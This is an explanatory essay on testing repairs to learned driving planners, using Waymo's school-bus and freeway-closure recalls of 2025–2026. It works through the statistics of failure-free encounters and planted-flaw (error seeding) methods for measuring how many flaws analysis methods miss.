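To repair the planner, developers might add recordings of red lights on empty roads and retrain it. They then need to test it at junctions that the analyst did not use and that are not in the new training data, because the planner may have memorised the added junctions. They could also retrain a second copy with the same number of ordinary recordings to see whether any extra training helps as much.

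The repaired planner may now stop for red shop signs or stay stopped when the light turns green, and either could lead to a rear-end collision. Testers therefore have to count unnecessary stops along with red-light violations.

A repair can work even if the diagnosis is wrong. If retraining made the planner slower near every junction, it might run fewer red lights regardless of why it had been running them. Developers could reasonably keep the repair, but they wouldn't know whether the flaw would return the next time they retrained.

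### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 are a real-world example of repairs that reached thousands of cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the first investigation on 17 October 2025 with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes robotaxis that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

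Waymo says its cars have features meant to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and that these features had caused no such trouble before. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo, this change caused the system to wrongly classify the car as blocking a priority vehicle, so the car drove on. If this account is right, an update to one part of the software created a new hazard in another.

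The remedy prioritised staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall. The same update included other changes to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell which change caused any improvement. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the problem and no collisions.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that this explanation covers all the cases. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that the car does not visibly slow down or stop in many of the videos. Wrongly deciding to move off again can't explain why a car never yielded. Koopman also speculates that Waymo had switched to end-to-end learning, but he offers no direct evidence.

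Some early reports of a failed repair are weak evidence because they describe events from before the repair was fully installed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the Austin school district filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that updates were in place. But the update did not reach every car until 17 November, so those five violations do not show that the finished remedy failed.

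Later events are more informative. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo was collecting data that month, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. Poor recognition would be a different cause from the one in the recall filing.

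NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes another case involving recognition. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November remedy could have worked as designed without preventing this. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

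In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will use the query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy defective.

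The update could still have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. If there were 16 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 20 in the 36 school weeks after it, most would have come after, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 72%. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as the news site Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

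Waymo left the filing's "description of the cause" blank. Its explanation elsewhere in the document points to a changed prediction method, but does not specify whether the error came from training data, an architecture, a training objective or a hand-written rule. The repair was not enough to stop the cars passing school buses, but the public record does not show which part of a model was at fault, or even that a trained model was.

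### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations dealt with freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. The April measures had evidently not covered entry between cones.

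Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. It attributed the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These are different flaws, because a car with the first may recognise the zone and still enter it.

The remedy addressed both flaws. It also slowed cars that detected a possible construction zone, improved their response to emergency vehicles and gave remote workers more ways to help. Making all these changes at once is sensible when road workers are at risk, but even if the incidents had stopped for good, nobody could have told which flaw had mattered. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

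On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that there were eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
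|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus still had its signals active | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update, 16–29 June 2026, with changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No software remedy yet, so the cars stay off freeways |

The November incidents may come from the flaw that the June update was meant to fix or from a different one. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents the hazard but doesn't remove the flaw that causes it.

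The second recall filed on 19 November had a narrower trigger. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision after a car followed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November. A trigger this specific is easy to recreate, but the repaired cars must also handle other officers, gestures and obstructions.

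### How many clean encounters are enough

The first incident reported in the November freeway recall happened about three months after the last car received the June update. A few months without incidents are stronger evidence of a successful repair if the cars encountered many closed lanes during that time.

Suppose a repaired car fails with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05:

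(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of n encounters without a failure would be below 5%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 encounters in total.

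Showing that a repair had an effect takes far less testing. If the old software failed in 1 encounter out of 200, 600 encounters without a failure would be unlikely at that rate. But this would show only that the new failure rate is probably below 1 in 200.

Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars. If each car met one stopped school bus every school day, 30,000 encounters would take 150 school days, most of a school year. Even at the target rate of 1 in 10,000, this fleet would illegally pass a bus about once every 50 school days.

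Real encounters are rarely independent. Suppose the 30,000 consist of 100 passes at each of 300 bus stops, and passes at the same stop have a correlation ρ of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per stop. Here the divisor is 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 2,750 independent encounters and a bound of roughly 1 in 900. A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but the same problem arises if they are small variations on a few scenes.

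The company also has to notice the failures. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(nd). If it detects one in ten, it would need 300,000 encounters with no detected failure. Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo as saying in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Waymo did not say how many encounters there were, so the bound can't be calculated.

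Strictly speaking, a new software release restarts the count, because changing one part can bring back an old flaw or create a new one. Waymo says its August 2025 release did this around school buses. For the same reason, Koopman objects to relying on the company's total of more than 100 million miles, most of which its cars drove with earlier software. Restarting after every update would be impractical, so developers rerun the old failures as regression tests and otherwise rely on the new version being similar to the old one. This approach is reasonable after a small change to a hand-written rule but harder to justify after retraining, which can change behaviour in situations very different from the one the developers wanted to fix.

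### Planting flaws to measure what a method misses

Counting clean encounters tests a repair, but it doesn't show how many other flaws the analysts missed. They can measure how often a method misses flaws if someone plants known ones in a model and records how many the method finds. Software engineers have long done this with ordinary programs and call it error seeding.

Developers could plant a flaw in a driving model by deleting every recording of a red light without a car in front, marking small debris as empty road, or training the finished network a little further on examples of the wrong behaviour. They then have to let the model drive to check that it shows the flaw. They also need unaltered models for comparison, because a method that reports a flaw in every model would find every planted flaw.

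If a method finds k of K planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is k/K, but this estimate is very uncertain when K is small. If the method finds 18 of 20, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even a method that finds all 20 could miss about 15% of flaws of the same kind, by the 3/n rule.

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose analysts find 15 of 20 planted flaws and 9 natural ones. If natural flaws are equally easy to find, the model has about 9 × 20/15 = 12 of them, and about three are still hidden.

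Without planted flaws, analysts can roughly estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap between two methods. For example, Sulaman and colleagues found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, including 13 found with both. If the two methods found hazards independently, the system would have 21 × 22/13 ≈ 36 hazards, six more than the 30 they found. The true number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the obvious hazards, which inflates the overlap.

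### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

Natural flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. Researchers can only plant flaws they can describe, and when they test their own method, they tend to choose flaws that suit it. The mailboxes and billboards planted in CADET's controlled benchmark are physically irrelevant objects, which is what CADET looks for. An analyst may not be able to describe a natural flaw, such as a dependence on some combination of road texture, shadow and speed.

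Planted flaws are also often stronger than natural ones. A planner trained to ignore red lights may ignore them completely, whereas a planner with a natural flaw might give the light some weight but the car ahead somewhat more, and so fail only in a few borderline scenes. In the tests of IF-CPS, 5% to 20% of the demonstrations were faulty, but a natural hazard could come from a handful of recordings among millions.

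The way developers plant a flaw can also make it easier to find. A short burst of extra training may change the network in a compact and unusual way, so a method that inspects features could detect the tampering even if it is poor at finding ordinary flaws. Leaving recordings out of the original training data should produce a more realistic flaw, because it develops along with everything else the model learns. However, this requires a full training run for each flaw, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

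Testers can reduce these problems by varying the strength of each flaw and having one group plant the flaws while another searches for them. A method that finds only the strongest flaws would then get a lower score. If a method misses even obvious planted flaws, there is little reason to trust it with natural ones, so a bad result is better evidence of how the method will perform on natural flaws than a good result is.

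### Comparing methods on the same planner

None of the studies of CADET, IF-CPS, DeepSTPA or UniSTPA had independent analysts compare methods on the same trained driving model. The CADET and IF-CPS experiments used known flaws, but each method's developers ran the tests. Sulaman and colleagues' comparison did not involve a learned driving model.

A trial would have to test each method on about 30 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that finds 90% of them and one that finds 60%. The organisers would also have to decide in advance what counts as finding a flaw, since an answer such as "poor generalisation at junctions" would fit almost any planner.

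To avoid the weaknesses of planted flaws, a company could give analysts an old software release with a natural flaw that its engineers later found and repaired, and see which methods identify the same flaw. Waymo's software from the autumn of 2025 would be an interesting candidate, but Waymo would first have to establish why its cars kept passing school buses after the repair.
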